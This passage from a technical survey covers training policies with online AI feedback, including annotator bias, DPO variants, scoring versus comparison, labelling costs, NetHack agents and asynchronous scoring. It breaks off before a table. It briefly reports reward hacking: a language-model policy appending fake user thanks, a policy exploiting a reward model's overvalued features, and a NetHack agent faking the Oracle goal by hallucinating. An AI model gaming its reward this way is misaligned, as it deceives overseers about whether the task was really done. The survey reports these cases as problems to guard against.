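Real biases can be this large. Lee and colleagues had models compare pairs of summaries in both orders. Google's PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and PaLM 2 Extra Small did so for 56%. In these cases, the Large model nearly always picked the first summary and the Extra Small model the second, so no fixed correction would suit both. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an even stronger effect in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which agreed with human raters on 94% of summary pairs when the summary they preferred came second and on 28% when it came first. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that position bias does most harm when two responses are close in quality,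 as two samples from the same policy often are.

The update in the fourth part also needs care, because the policy's weights $\theta$ affect the loss in two ways. They set the probabilities inside the loss, and they determine which responses the policy samples in the first place. The full gradient of the expected loss $\ell$ has a term for each:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1|x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2|x)\big].$$

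Guo and colleagues keep only the first term. In code, they place a stop-gradient on the sampling and labelling, so the optimiser treats the finished pair as fixed data. The update is then the same as in offline DPO, and existing training code needs no new loss. Dropping the second term seems to lose little of value, because that term would reward the policy for sampling pairs with a low loss, meaning pairs it already ranks correctly, and not necessarily for writing better responses.

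### What the human raters preferred

In most of these experiments, the policy was PaLM 2 Extra Small and the annotator was PaLM 2 Large. A different model, Gemini Pro, judged the responses in the automatic evaluations, to reduce the risk of favouring a policy for matching its annotator's preferences.

On summarisation, offline DPO improved at first, but its performance fell sharply at around 3,500 steps as it overfitted its dataset. Online DPO kept improving and overtook it after about 4,000 steps. Human raters compared the best checkpoint of each, so the offline policy's late decline doesn't explain their preferences. They preferred the online policy's summary 63.7% of the time and the offline policy's 7.7%, with ties in the rest. They also preferred the online policy on helpfulness, by 58.6% to 20.2%, and on harmlessness, by 60.3% to 3.8%. IPO and SLiC gained about as much from online training.

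Raters also compared summaries from four policies side by side. They preferred the online DPO summary 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and standard RLAIF's 3%.

Online DPO wrote noticeably longer responses, which people and models tend to favour. Guo and colleagues therefore grouped the summaries by length and compared average quality within each group, where online DPO still scored highest. On helpfulness, He and colleagues also found that online DPO wrote longer responses, averaging 654 characters against 275 for offline DPO. On harmlessness its responses were much shorter, at 45 characters against 115, so online feedback doesn't lengthen responses on every task.

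### Three changes at once

The main comparison is weaker evidence for online feedback than the margins suggest. The offline arm learned from human labels on other models' responses, all collected before training, while the online arm learned from PaLM 2 Large's labels on the policy's own responses, collected during training. The arms therefore differed in the labeller, the source of the responses and the timing of the labels, so the online arm's win of 63.7% to 7.7% can't be attributed to any one of these.

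Other comparisons in the paper separate some of these factors. Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with the frozen reward model from their RLAIF run in place of the annotator. This version beat RLAIF, which used the same reward model and also trained on the policy's own responses, so the difference comes from the training algorithm. But the reward-model version won less than 30% of the time against online DPO with the annotator, which had the same loss and source of responses but a different evaluator.

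Guo and colleagues attribute this second gap to the reward model's failure to generalise as the policy's responses change. Model size is another possible cause. They trained the reward model using Lee and colleagues' procedure, which starts from PaLM 2 Extra Small, so the live annotator was probably much larger.

They also varied the annotator while keeping everything else in the online arm the same. The table shows how often online DPO won on summarisation, as judged by Gemini Pro.

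| Annotator | Against the starting policy | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra Small | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2 Large | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

All three policies learned from fresh labels on their own responses, but only the one with the Large annotator beat offline DPO. With an annotator the size of the policy, online DPO beat offline DPO only 35.8% of the time. Human raters saw a smaller gap, giving this policy an average quality score of 3.41 out of 5 and offline DPO 3.46. Fresh labels from a poor annotator weren't enough to beat stored human labels. Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2 Extra Small agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the Large model.

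On another task, helpfulness, online DPO beat offline DPO even with a weak annotator. With PaLM 2 Small as the policy, online DPO won 59% of the time when the Extra Small model was the annotator and 89% when the Large model was.

The experiment did not include offline DPO on the stored responses with labels from PaLM 2 Large, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from replacing the human labels. Tang and colleagues used the same preference information in both arms of a controlled study, and their results suggest that the source of the responses matters on its own.

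A newer experiment suggests the opposite. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B, an open multilingual model, with offline and online DPO, also using the same reward model to label the pairs for both. On seven Danish tasks, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and held the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. The proposed explanation is a feedback loop in which the policy finds features that the reward model overvalues and produces more of them. The differences are all under a point, and the tasks mostly test language understanding and knowledge, which preference training may barely affect. Even so, the result suggests that a reward model that works well for labelling a fixed dataset may be too unreliable to label the policy's own responses during training.

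### Using the score as the reward

Direct RLAIF (d-RLAIF), Lee and colleagues' direct-scoring method, needs only one response per prompt. The reward is the annotator's average rating of that response, with each possible rating weighted by the probability the annotator gives it. As in PPO, a second network predicts the reward and the policy learns to score above that prediction, with the usual KL penalty.

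Lee and colleagues compared this with standard RLAIF, using PaLM 2 Extra Small as the annotator in both cases. On summarisation, raters preferred d-RLAIF to the starting policy 74% of the time, and standard RLAIF to the starting policy 68% of the time. They preferred d-RLAIF to standard RLAIF 60% of the time. Part of the advantage came from length, and correcting for it reduces the three figures to 65%, 59% and 56%. On helpfulness, raters preferred d-RLAIF to the starting policy 66% of the time, even though the annotator and the starting policy were the same model. A model can therefore improve by learning from its own judgements, at least over a short run.

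"RLAIF vs. RLHF: Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with AI Feedback" offers two explanations for d-RLAIF's advantage over standard RLAIF. The reward model loses information when it learns from the annotator's labels, and it becomes outdated as the policy changes. The first explanation looks doubtful, because the reward model trained on the Extra Small annotator's labels agreed with human preferences on 66.4% of held-out pairs, while the annotator itself agreed on 62.7% of a different sample. The comparison also changed the annotator's task. In standard RLAIF, the annotator compared two summaries, and it picked the same position 56% of the time when their order was swapped. In d-RLAIF, it saw one summary at a time, which ruled out position bias, so some of the gain may come from the easier task.

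### Direct advantage regression

He and colleagues set out to keep the scores but drop the reinforcement learning machinery. Their method, direct advantage regression (DAR), turns each update into supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own responses, with better responses counting for more. The policy writes $K$ responses to a prompt (four in their main runs) and the annotator scores each from 1 to 10. Subtracting the average of the four gives each response's advantage, which the method then normalises across the batch to give $\hat{A}_i$. The loss is

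$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x), \qquad w_i = \min\!\big(q_i^{\,\alpha/\tau}\, e^{\hat{A}_i/\tau},\; 20\big),$$

where $\tau = \alpha + \beta$, and $q_i$ is the response's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the version of the policy that wrote it. The weights come from an objective with two KL penalties. The one with coefficient $\alpha$ keeps the policy near the reference model, as in ordinary RLHF, and the one with coefficient $\beta$ limits how far it moves in a single round. The first factor in the weight discounts responses that the policy now writes more readily than the reference model did. The second raises the weight of responses that scored above average. No weight is negative, so a bad response is mostly ignored, whereas DPO and GRPO push its probability down.

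The method's main settings discard much of the finer information that scores carry over a binary preference, even though that information is the case for using the method. The two coefficients add up to 0.05. Ignoring the first factor, a response that scores 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap of 20, because $e^{0.15/0.05}$ is about 20, while one that scores 0.15 below average gets a weight of 0.05. In practice, the policy copies responses that are clearly above average and skips those clearly below, and the exact scores make little difference.

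He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with the 72-billion-parameter version as annotator. The table shows win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and average response lengths in characters. RLOO, which is related to GRPO, compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt.

| Method | Labels | Summaries: win rate | Length | Helpfulness: win rate | Length |
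|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Human, stored | 67.2% | 160 | 81.3% | 275 |
| Online DPO | AI comparisons | 78.5% | 207 | 89.8% | 654 |
| RLOO | AI scores | 80.2% | 162 | 88.3% | 379 |
| Imitating the best of four | AI scores | 98.1% | 409 | 88.3% | 502 |
| DAR | AI scores | 98.3% | 250 | 92.7% | 362 |

DAR had the highest win rate on both tasks and on harmlessness. But RLOO, which also learned from scores, finished within two points of online DPO, so DAR's lead doesn't show that scores are better than comparisons. On summaries, imitating the best of the four responses did as well as DAR, although it produced much longer text. The clearest advantage of scores was efficiency, since by He and colleagues' count the score-based methods needed three to five times fewer annotations than the comparison-based ones. As in the earlier study, the offline arm is confounded because its labels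 came from people.

### Comparisons or scores

The studies disagree about which format gives more accurate labels. He et al. had ten models score the two responses in each pair separately and treated the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. This generally matched human choices better than asking the same models to compare the responses. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, agreement with humans on summaries was 79.3% with scores and 72.8% with comparisons.

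*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found the opposite with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. The model could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 60% of the pairs tied. With a tie counted as half right, GPT-5 picked the better response 60.5% of the time when it scored the two separately and 80.6% of the time when it compared them directly. When it compared pairs that had tied despite a real difference in quality, it nearly always picked one response, and 78.5% of those picks were correct.

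*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two Gemini models judging descriptions of a simulated moon lander. The models were 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate when comparing descriptions than when scoring them, and about half the score pairs tied. The stronger model compared more accurately than the weaker one but scored less accurately, because it gave the same few scores so often.

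Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies combined their labels. He et al. averaged the accuracy of the two orders, so a verdict that flipped with the order counted as right once and wrong once. Averaging the probabilities first, as in online AI feedback, could have given the right answer in some of those cases, so their figures may understate how accurate comparison can be. Ties also matter, because on pairs without a tie, Landesberg's separate scores were right 75.2% of the time, much closer to the 81.1% for comparison. The probability-weighted score in d-RLAIF would break many of these ties, though small differences between such scores may be mostly noise.

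Training depends on how accurately an annotator compares responses to the same prompt, since GRPO, RLOO and DAR all subtract the prompt's average score. Landesberg found a correlation of 0.47 between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores over the whole dataset, but only 0.27 within prompts. Much of the overall agreement came from both sets of scores being low on the same hard prompts, so the overall correlation makes the annotator look more useful for training than it is.

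Scores can also bunch at the top of the scale. *QUEST* (2026), on training research agents, found that scoring reports criterion by criterion gave a total of about 1, the maximum, in roughly half of cases. *QUEST* then tried comparing each of the policy's reports with one from a stronger teacher model, but the policy lost nearly every time, which was equally uninformative. Online AI feedback avoids such one-sided comparisons because both responses come from the same policy. Identical scores also matter when a judge's score is only one part of the reward, as is often the case for code or plans that a program can also test. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that if the judge gives every response in a GRPO group the same score, only the test results can rank them.

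Comparisons can be used with GRPO and RLOO too. A response's distance from the group average is the average of its differences from every response in the group:

$$r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_i - r_j).$$

If an annotator prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability $p$, the Bradley-Terry model gives a reward difference of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ between them. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) notes that both algorithms need only these differences.

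Comparing responses in pairs takes many more annotator calls than scoring them as the number of responses grows. Two responses need two calls whether the developer scores each one or compares them in both orders. For eight responses, scoring takes 8 calls and comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. *RewardAnything* (2025) avoids this by using a model that reads, scores and ranks all the candidates in a single call. In the moon-lander test, ranking a whole group was nearly as accurate as comparing pairs (65.7% against 66.0% for the stronger model).

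More accurate labels don't guarantee a better policy. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites gains from training on pairs in mathematical reasoning and speech assessment, but on Atari games neither format consistently did better. In practice, the choice between comparing and scoring responses depends on the algorithm. Comparison suits DPO and costs no more than scoring. Scoring is far cheaper for large groups of responses, but the developer should first check how often scores tie within a prompt.

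A middle course is to compare responses but keep the annotator's confidence, which OAIF discards by recording only which response is preferred. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives more weight to pairs on which the annotator is more confident. With a 0.5-billion-parameter annotator, a 14-billion-parameter policy trained using DPO with these weights beat the starting model 83.1% of the time, averaged over three datasets. The win rate was 80.7% with an earlier method of learning from a weak annotator and 77.8% with human labels. This training was offline, but the same weights could also be used in an online loss.

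### The labelling bill

Guo and colleagues used batches of 128 pairs and saw the policy's behaviour change visibly after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 pairs. Labelling each pair in both orders takes 512,000 annotator calls. Their summarisation runs lasted about 12,000 steps, which comes to about 1.5 million pairs and 3.1 million calls.

The summarisation dataset that Lee and colleagues labelled has 92,000 pairs. They estimated that each label would cost 5.7 cents at GPT-4's 2023 prices, based on two calls per label, each with 830 tokens of input and 61 of written reasoning. Prices have changed since, but the ratios in the table still hold.

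| | Pairs | Calls in two orders | Input tokens | Cost at 2023 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset labelled once | 92,000 | 184,000 | 0.15 billion | $5,200 |
| 2,000 online steps | 256,000 | 512,000 | 0.42 billion | $14,600 |
| 12,000 online steps | 1,536,000 | 3,072,000 | 2.55 billion | $87,600 |

A full online run costs about 17 times as much to label as the dataset. The gap widens with repeated training, because each online run produces new responses that need new labels. Ten full runs to tune the learning rate and $\beta$ would need 167 times as many labels as the dataset. Labelling online also takes time during the run, which is a problem if the annotator is slower than the policy.

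Lee and colleagues point out that the annotator in standard RLAIF never runs during reinforcement learning, so a developer could label a fixed dataset with a much larger annotator for the same money. This could matter because Guo and colleagues' results depended strongly on the annotator's size.

Asking about each pair once, in a random order, instead of in both orders cuts the cost of online labelling by halving the number of calls. Position bias then adds noise without consistently favouring either response. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* tested different kinds of label errors on the moon-lander task, with about a quarter of the labels wrong in each case. Errors that depended on position lowered the final return only from 262 to 250, while errors scattered at random lowered it to 70. Those labels were simulated and the policy was a small control network, so label errors may do more harm when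 the policy is a language model.

### Changing the annotator's prompt

Online labelling lets a developer change what the policy learns by editing the annotator's instructions. Guo and colleagues showed this with response length on the helpfulness task. When they instructed the annotator to prefer helpful responses, the trained policy's answers averaged about 120 tokens. For a second policy, they added a rule to prefer the shorter response when two were similar in quality, and its answers averaged about 90. For a third, they asked for the most helpful, honest and shortest response, and its answers averaged about 40.

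Quality fell as answers got shorter. Human raters gave the three policies average scores of 4.08, 3.72 and 3.26, and the starting policy 3.19, so the policy with the shortest answers kept little of the improvement. But each change in length took only a new prompt and a new training run, while standard RLAIF would need a relabelled dataset and a new reward model. Relabelling also can't add responses that the dataset lacks, and a stored dataset may contain few good 40-token answers. When an online policy starts to write shorter answers, the annotator has shorter ones to choose between.

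In early experiments, the policy learned to continue the conversation by adding a line in which the user thanked it for its help. Guo and colleagues stopped this the same way, by instructing the annotator to treat such responses as unhelpful. They left this instruction out of the evaluation prompt.

An instruction only works if the annotator can apply it to what the policy is producing at the time. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* tested this on the moon-lander task by also requiring the craft to land on the left half of the pad, which the ordinary reward ignores. Before training, the annotator picked the left landing in 98% of left-right pairs, but in the first trial every run crashed in every episode. An untrained policy almost always crashes, so the annotator was comparing one crash with another, and the descriptions it read left out the craft's speed. With speed and leg contact added to the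 descriptions, all five runs learned to finish on the left. But only 27% of episodes ended in a landing, compared with 92% when error-free comparisons replaced the annotator's.

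## When the annotator is slower than the policy

A language-model policy writes slowly enough that an annotator can often judge each response as it appears, but a policy that plays a video game can pass through tens of thousands of situations a second, far more than any annotator can judge. Motif and ONI, two systems for the game NetHack, show what a developer has to change in that case. Motif has an annotator label a stored dataset before reinforcement learning starts, while ONI has the annotator label data as the policy trains. The two systems use the same network design for the policy and much of the same annotator prompt, so they offer an unusually clean comparison between fixed and online feedback.

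### Motif: label first, then train

In NetHack, the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects treasure. Episodes are very long, and many tasks give no reward until the player reaches a distant goal. The game prints a short message on 10 to 20% of screens, such as "You find a hidden passage." A language model with knowledge of the game can identify this as a good outcome, and both systems turn such judgements into an extra reward.

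Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, did this in three phases:

1. They trained policies for a billion steps to maximise the in-game score and saved episodes along the way. From about 10 million stored screens they drew 500,000 pairs. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 then picked the message in each pair that showed more progress, or neither.
2. They fitted a small reward model to these preferences, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
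3. They froze the reward model and trained a new policy with reinforcement learning, either on its scores alone or on those scores plus the game's own reward.

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the raw score $r$ of a message needs rescaling before it can serve as a reward. Klissarov and colleagues used

$$r_{\mathrm{int}} = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \nu \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad z = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},$$

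where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the stored data and $\nu$ is their median. The threshold removes noise from the lower half of the scores. They also divided the reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the episode, so a second appearance earns an eighth as much as the first. Without this division, the policy got stuck trying to use objects that the game settings didn't let it use.

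A policy trained on this reward alone achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. But Motif needs a dataset first, and its dataset came from policies trained on the score, which rewards progress often. A developer whose task rewards only final success may have no such source of varied play. Mediocre data may be enough, however, because Motif still performed well when Klissarov and colleagues removed the highest-scoring episodes from the dataset, or both the highest and the lowest. Even so, collecting the data takes a billion steps.

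### Why ONI can't label everything

In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) eliminated the stored dataset. Their system, ONI, plays the game, labels messages, fits the reward and trains the policy at the same time.

ONI runs 480 copies of NetHack, which together take about 32,000 steps a second without an annotator. A full run lasts 2 billion steps, or 19 to 20 hours. In that time, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 annotator on its own A100 GPU labels about 810,000 messages, or 12 a second, which is 0.04% of the steps. With an older V100 GPU, the share is 0.02% or less. At the A100's rate, labelling every step of one run would take more than five years. Labelling is slow partly because the annotator is prompted to write out background knowledge about NetHack and analyse the message before giving a label.

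The labels cover more of the policy's experience than the 0.04% figure implies, because many messages recur and ONI reuses the stored label each time. Even so, the policy encounters most new messages before the annotator has seen them. Zheng and colleagues chose to keep the policy running and label what they could, rather than pause the game to let the annotator catch up.

### What ONI changes

| Change | What it prevents |
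|---|---|
| Annotator on a separate server | Competition for processors that the game and the policy already keep busy |
| Queues that never make the policy wait | Training that stops while the annotator writes |
| Newest messages labelled first | A growing backlog that spends labels on what an old policy did |
| A stored table of messages and labels | Paying to label the same message again |
| A reward model trained alongside the policy | Messages going unrewarded because the annotator hasn't reached them |
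| A wait for 25,000 labels before continuous reward updates | Overfitting to the first few labels |
| Running means and standard deviations | Reliance on statistics from a finished dataset |

Zheng and colleagues chose newest-first selection for its simplicity and suggest that prioritising the messages with the least certain reward-model predictions might work better. Until ONI has 25,000 labels, which takes a little over half an hour at the average labelling rate, it runs only a few reward-model updates each time new labels arrive. After that, it updates the model continuously.

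The running statistics replace $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in Motif's formula, and a quantile of the normal distribution replaces the dataset's median. In the main runs this sets $\nu$ to zero, so every message that scores above the running mean earns a reward. As a side effect, the same message can earn a different reward later in the run even if the reward model hasn't changed, which is a form of score shift.

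With the annotator attached but no reward model to train, the system takes 30,000 steps a second, about 94% of its original speed. Training a reward model as well lowers this to 26,000, or 81%. The annotator itself therefore slows the policy only slightly, although it needs a second machine.

### Three kinds of reward

Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of using the labels.

*Retrieval* stores the annotator's judgement of whether a message is helpful and looks it up whenever the message appears. The reward is 1 for a helpful message and 0 for an unhelpful or unlabelled one. This needs no reward model, but a label for "You kill the newt!" gives no information about "You kill the gecko!"

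*Classification* uses the same yes-or-no labels to train a reward model that predicts whether a message is helpful. The policy receives a reward of 1 when the predicted probability is above one half. The model can score messages that resemble labelled ones, but it gives the same reward for finding a few gold pieces as for finding hundreds.

*Ranking* follows Motif. The annotator compares two messages, and the reward model learns a continuous score from the comparisons. In principle the score can distinguish a small success from a large one, but each label requires the annotator to analyse two messages.

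Ranking was also sensitive to which messages the annotator received. When Zheng and colleagues removed duplicates before forming pairs, the policy failed to learn. The list of distinct messages levelled off at about 70,000, and the blank message, which the policy encounters constantly, was only one of them. It hardly ever reached the annotator, so the reward model probably learned a poor score for the message it had to score most often. Keeping duplicates fixed the problem, because common messages then made up a large share of the pairs. Retrieval needs only one label per message, so removing duplicates does not harm it in this way.

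### How well online labelling worked

The comparison covered four tasks: maximising the game score, reaching the staircases on the third and fourth dungeon levels, and finding a character called the Oracle. ONI with classification matched Motif on all but the Oracle task, without the extra billion steps or the score-trained policies that supplied Motif's data. Policies trained only on the game's own reward failed completely on the three tasks with rare rewards. When Zheng and colleagues removed the game's reward and trained only on the annotator's reward, classification beat Motif on three of four measures of progress.

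Motif's lead on the Oracle task is hard to interpret. Klissarov and colleagues had found that their policy learned to eat a hallucinogenic monster and then wait until another monster appeared to it as the Oracle, which the game counted as success. It almost never looked for the real Oracle. Motif could still complete a version of the task that ruled out this trick, but less often. Its higher success rate may partly reflect how well it learned the trick.

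Retrieval performed almost as well as classification, probably because the early part of the game repeats the same useful messages. Ranking gave no clear improvement over classification. Giving the annotator four GPUs instead of one roughly doubled the number of labels but made no significant difference to performance on the two tasks tested, which suggests that many of the labels were redundant.

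The kinds of reward differed more in performance when labels were scarce. Zheng and colleagues randomly discarded 99% of the labels before they reached the table, leaving about 8,000 for a run of 2 billion steps. Retrieval then performed much worse, while classification did about as well as before. A developer with a slow annotator would therefore gain more from a reward model that generalises than from faster labelling.

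These tasks are easy to annotate, however. A baseline that used no language model, and instead rewarded messages whose words resembled those in the goal description, did nearly as well as Motif and ONI. It failed only on goals that required more understanding. Its policy for collecting gold without killing monsters behaved almost identically to its policy for killing monsters without collecting gold, while ONI's two policies behaved differently. The finding that a few thousand labels suffice may not extend to tasks where situations are harder to judge.

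### Discarding labels that depend on order

If extra labels add little, a developer can use the annotator's time to make each label more accurate. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a simulated robot arm that learns to press buttons and open doors. In its method, RL-SaLLM-F, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini receives the coordinates of two short movements and judges which is closer to achieving the goal. It labels 20 pairs every 5,000 steps, up to 2,000 pairs per run.

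The labels were poor at first. On the button task, they agreed with the task's built-in reward on only 58.2% of pairs. Early in training, both movements in a pair are usually failures, so they are hard to rank.

Tu and colleagues therefore ask the annotator about each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. They keep the label if the annotator chooses the same movement both times and discard the pair otherwise. Accuracy on the button task rose to 64.8%. In the full method, the check discarded between 34% and 38% of pairs on the four tasks they analysed.

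A simple model shows how much to expect from such a check. Suppose the annotator is right with probability $p$ in each order and the two verdicts are independent. Then

$$\text{share kept} = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{accuracy of kept labels} = \frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

For $p = 0.582$, this predicts an accuracy of 66% with 49% of pairs discarded. The actual accuracy was close to 66%, but the check discarded fewer pairs, so the two verdicts were probably not independent. The check can't detect a mistake that the annotator makes in both orders. Some of the gain may also come from the policy, since better labels lead to better movements, which are easier to compare.

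Tu and colleagues also tried keeping the inconsistent pairs and labelling them as ties. The reward model learned less efficiently. With a target of one half, the loss for a pair whose total scores differ by $d$ is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest at $d=0$. A tie label therefore pushes the reward model to score the two movements equally, although the inconsistent answers show only that the annotator couldn't tell them apart. Early in training there are many such pairs, and the false ties can outweigh the useful labels. Motif and ONI's ranking reward also train on ties, but there the annotator has actually answered that neither message is better.

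Discarding inconsistent pairs adds a lot of time when the annotator is slow. If 37% of pairs are discarded, each label kept takes 3.2 calls. Online AI feedback also uses two calls per pair, but it averages the probabilities and keeps every pair. Averaging seems better when the probabilities are available and the annotator favors one position by a steady amount. Discarding is safer when the annotator gives only a verdict and is inconsistent because it cannot reliably distinguish the responses.

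The check alone wasn't enough for the robot arm's policy to learn the button task. The annotator also had to write out imagined movements that achieved the goal, which the reward model learned to score above the real ones. The full method cost $2.19 in annotator fees per run, compared with $1.75 without the check.

*MLLM-as-an-Annotator* (2026) uses a similar filter to train a model on questions about videos. One copy of the model writes questions and answers during training, and the method accepts an answer only if another copy, acting as the teacher, reproduces it.

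### Relabelling stored experience

ONI trains its policy on each piece of experience about once, then discards it. Robot-control methods often keep experience in a *replay buffer* and train on it many times, which takes fewer simulator steps but leaves outdated rewards in the buffer when the reward model changes. If the old reward model gave a movement 0.9 and the new one gives similar movements 0.2, the buffer holds both rewards, and the policy gets contradictory information about the same behaviour.

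Early work on learning from human preferences avoided this by using on-policy algorithms, which need far more experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept the replay buffer and recalculated every reward in it after each update to the reward model. Recalculating the rewards significantly improved performance on a task where a four-legged robot learns to walk, with the same 1,400 preference labels. RL-SaLLM-F also recalculates the rewards in its buffer.

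Relabelling requires rerunning only the small reward model, with no new calls to the annotator. The old preferences remain valid because which of two movements is better doesn't depend on the current reward model. Only a change in the annotator's instructions would require new labels.

### Scoring language-model responses during generation

Language-model training has far fewer outputs to label. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) generate 512 responses per training step in about two and a half minutes, or roughly three a second, and score all of them.

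An ordinary reward model can keep up with the policy fairly easily because it scores a finished response in one pass. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), this takes considerably less compute than generating the response token by token. Delays arise when the evaluator has to write out its reasoning or apply many criteria. Weng and colleagues' evaluator checks each response against a rubric, one criterion at a time, and also gives it an overall score.

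The usual remedy is to score finished responses while the policy is still generating others. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which trains models to write critiques, also measured the effect. The table gives the time per training step in seconds.

| System | Without the added scoring | Scoring after generation | Scoring during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, Qwen3.5 evaluator | 313 | 563 | 449 |
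| Weng and colleagues, faster Qwen3 evaluator | 313 | not reported | 337 |
| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, 7 billion parameters | 156 | 289 | 196 |
| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, 32 billion parameters | 655 | 874 | 766 |

Overlapping the two stages roughly halved the added time or did better, but it has a limit. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which trains image generators, gives the saving in an idealised case. If a step has $K$ batches, and each takes $t_g$ to generate and $t_r$ to score, overlapping saves

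$$(K-1)\,\min(t_g, t_r).$$

Even with many small batches, overlapping generation and scoring can't bring the combined time below that of the slower stage. With the Qwen3.5 evaluator, generation took 156 seconds and scoring took 247, so overlapping them could save at most 156 seconds, and it saved 112. To go below 247 seconds, a developer needs more scoring hardware or a faster evaluator.

Both options have drawbacks. Weng and colleagues already used 16 GPUs for scoring, as many as for training, so the times in the table don't account for half the hardware. Their faster evaluator added only 8% to the step time but was less accurate. It scored 78.1 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether an evaluator ranks the better response higher, while the slower one scored 85.1. Since a weak annotator can cancel the benefit of online feedback, a developer should check how much accuracy they would lose before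 switching to a faster one.

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the online retailer Shopee, also overlaps scoring with generation, for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. In these systems, the policy isn't updated until every score has arrived, a rule *Think Before You Score* states explicitly. Asynchronous scoring alone therefore adds no staleness, meaning it doesn't make the policy learn from responses by older versions of itself. *DORA* (2026) uses a different technique, asynchronous training, which lets the policy update before all responses from the previous step are complete. The policy then learns from responses by several recent versions of itself, up to a set limit of staleness.

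### Which of ONI's changes carry over

The systems above show that the separate server and the non-blocking queue carry over directly, but labelling only the newest outputs does not carry over because GRPO needs a score for every response in a group.

For the same reason, a developer can't give unlabelled outputs a reward of zero, as is common in retrieval. Suppose four equally good responses should each score 0.8, but one score arrives too late and counts as 0. GRPO then gives the other three an advantage of 0.58 and the fourth −1.73, so the policy learns to avoid a good response because the evaluator was slow. It is safer to wait for the score, or to leave the response out of both the average and the update.

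*Found-RL* (Qu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the second course in a driving simulator, where waiting would stall the simulation. Requests to a vision-language model go into a shared queue, and the server processes them in small batches, starting each batch when it is full or when a short time limit runs out. Each stored step records whether the model's advice arrived, and the training loss uses the advice only if it did.

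Storing labels for reuse helps little with language models, because two long responses are rarely identical. But the evaluator's instructions repeat across requests, so *Think Before You Score* saves time by processing them once and caching the result. Weng and colleagues write a rubric for each prompt before training and reuse it for every response to that prompt.

Running averages matter less under GRPO, because subtracting the group average cancels any offset that all the responses share. Waiting for enough labels matters only if the developer trains a reward model during the run, which risks overfitting to the first few labels, as in NetHack. Relabelling is useful when a language-model policy trains on stored responses, such as DPO pairs ranked by a reward model that has since changed.

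## How often to generate new responses

During online training, a copy of the policy usually generates the responses on machines set up for fast generation. The policy changes at every update, so the copy becomes outdated until the developer refreshes it with the latest weights. The *synchronisation interval*, $s$, is the number of updates between refreshes. At $s=1$, the current policy generates every response. At $s=10$, the responses are up to nine updates old when the policy learns from them, and with no refreshes they amount to a fixed dataset.

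A longer interval saves time because the copy can write the responses for many updates at once. It also gives a slow annotator more time to label them. Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment suggested that a policy can tolerate some delay, and later work has tried to find out how much.

### The same evaluator at every interval

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO at several intervals, from $s=1$ to a single set of responses generated before training. They call the settings in between *semi-online*. They also ran GRPO, but only at $s=1$.

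There were two tasks. In the open-ended task, the policy answered 1,000 requests that users had sent to ChatGPT, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt. In the other task, the policy answered maths problems and a program checked the final answers. DPO then paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one, and skipped any prompt that didn't produce both.

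Every arm of a task used the same frozen evaluator, including the offline arm, which trained on responses that the starting policy had written and this evaluator had labelled. The comparison therefore avoids the main weakness of Guo and colleagues' experiment, where the labeller changed along with the age of the responses. In the table, a dash means that Lanchantin and colleagues report no score.

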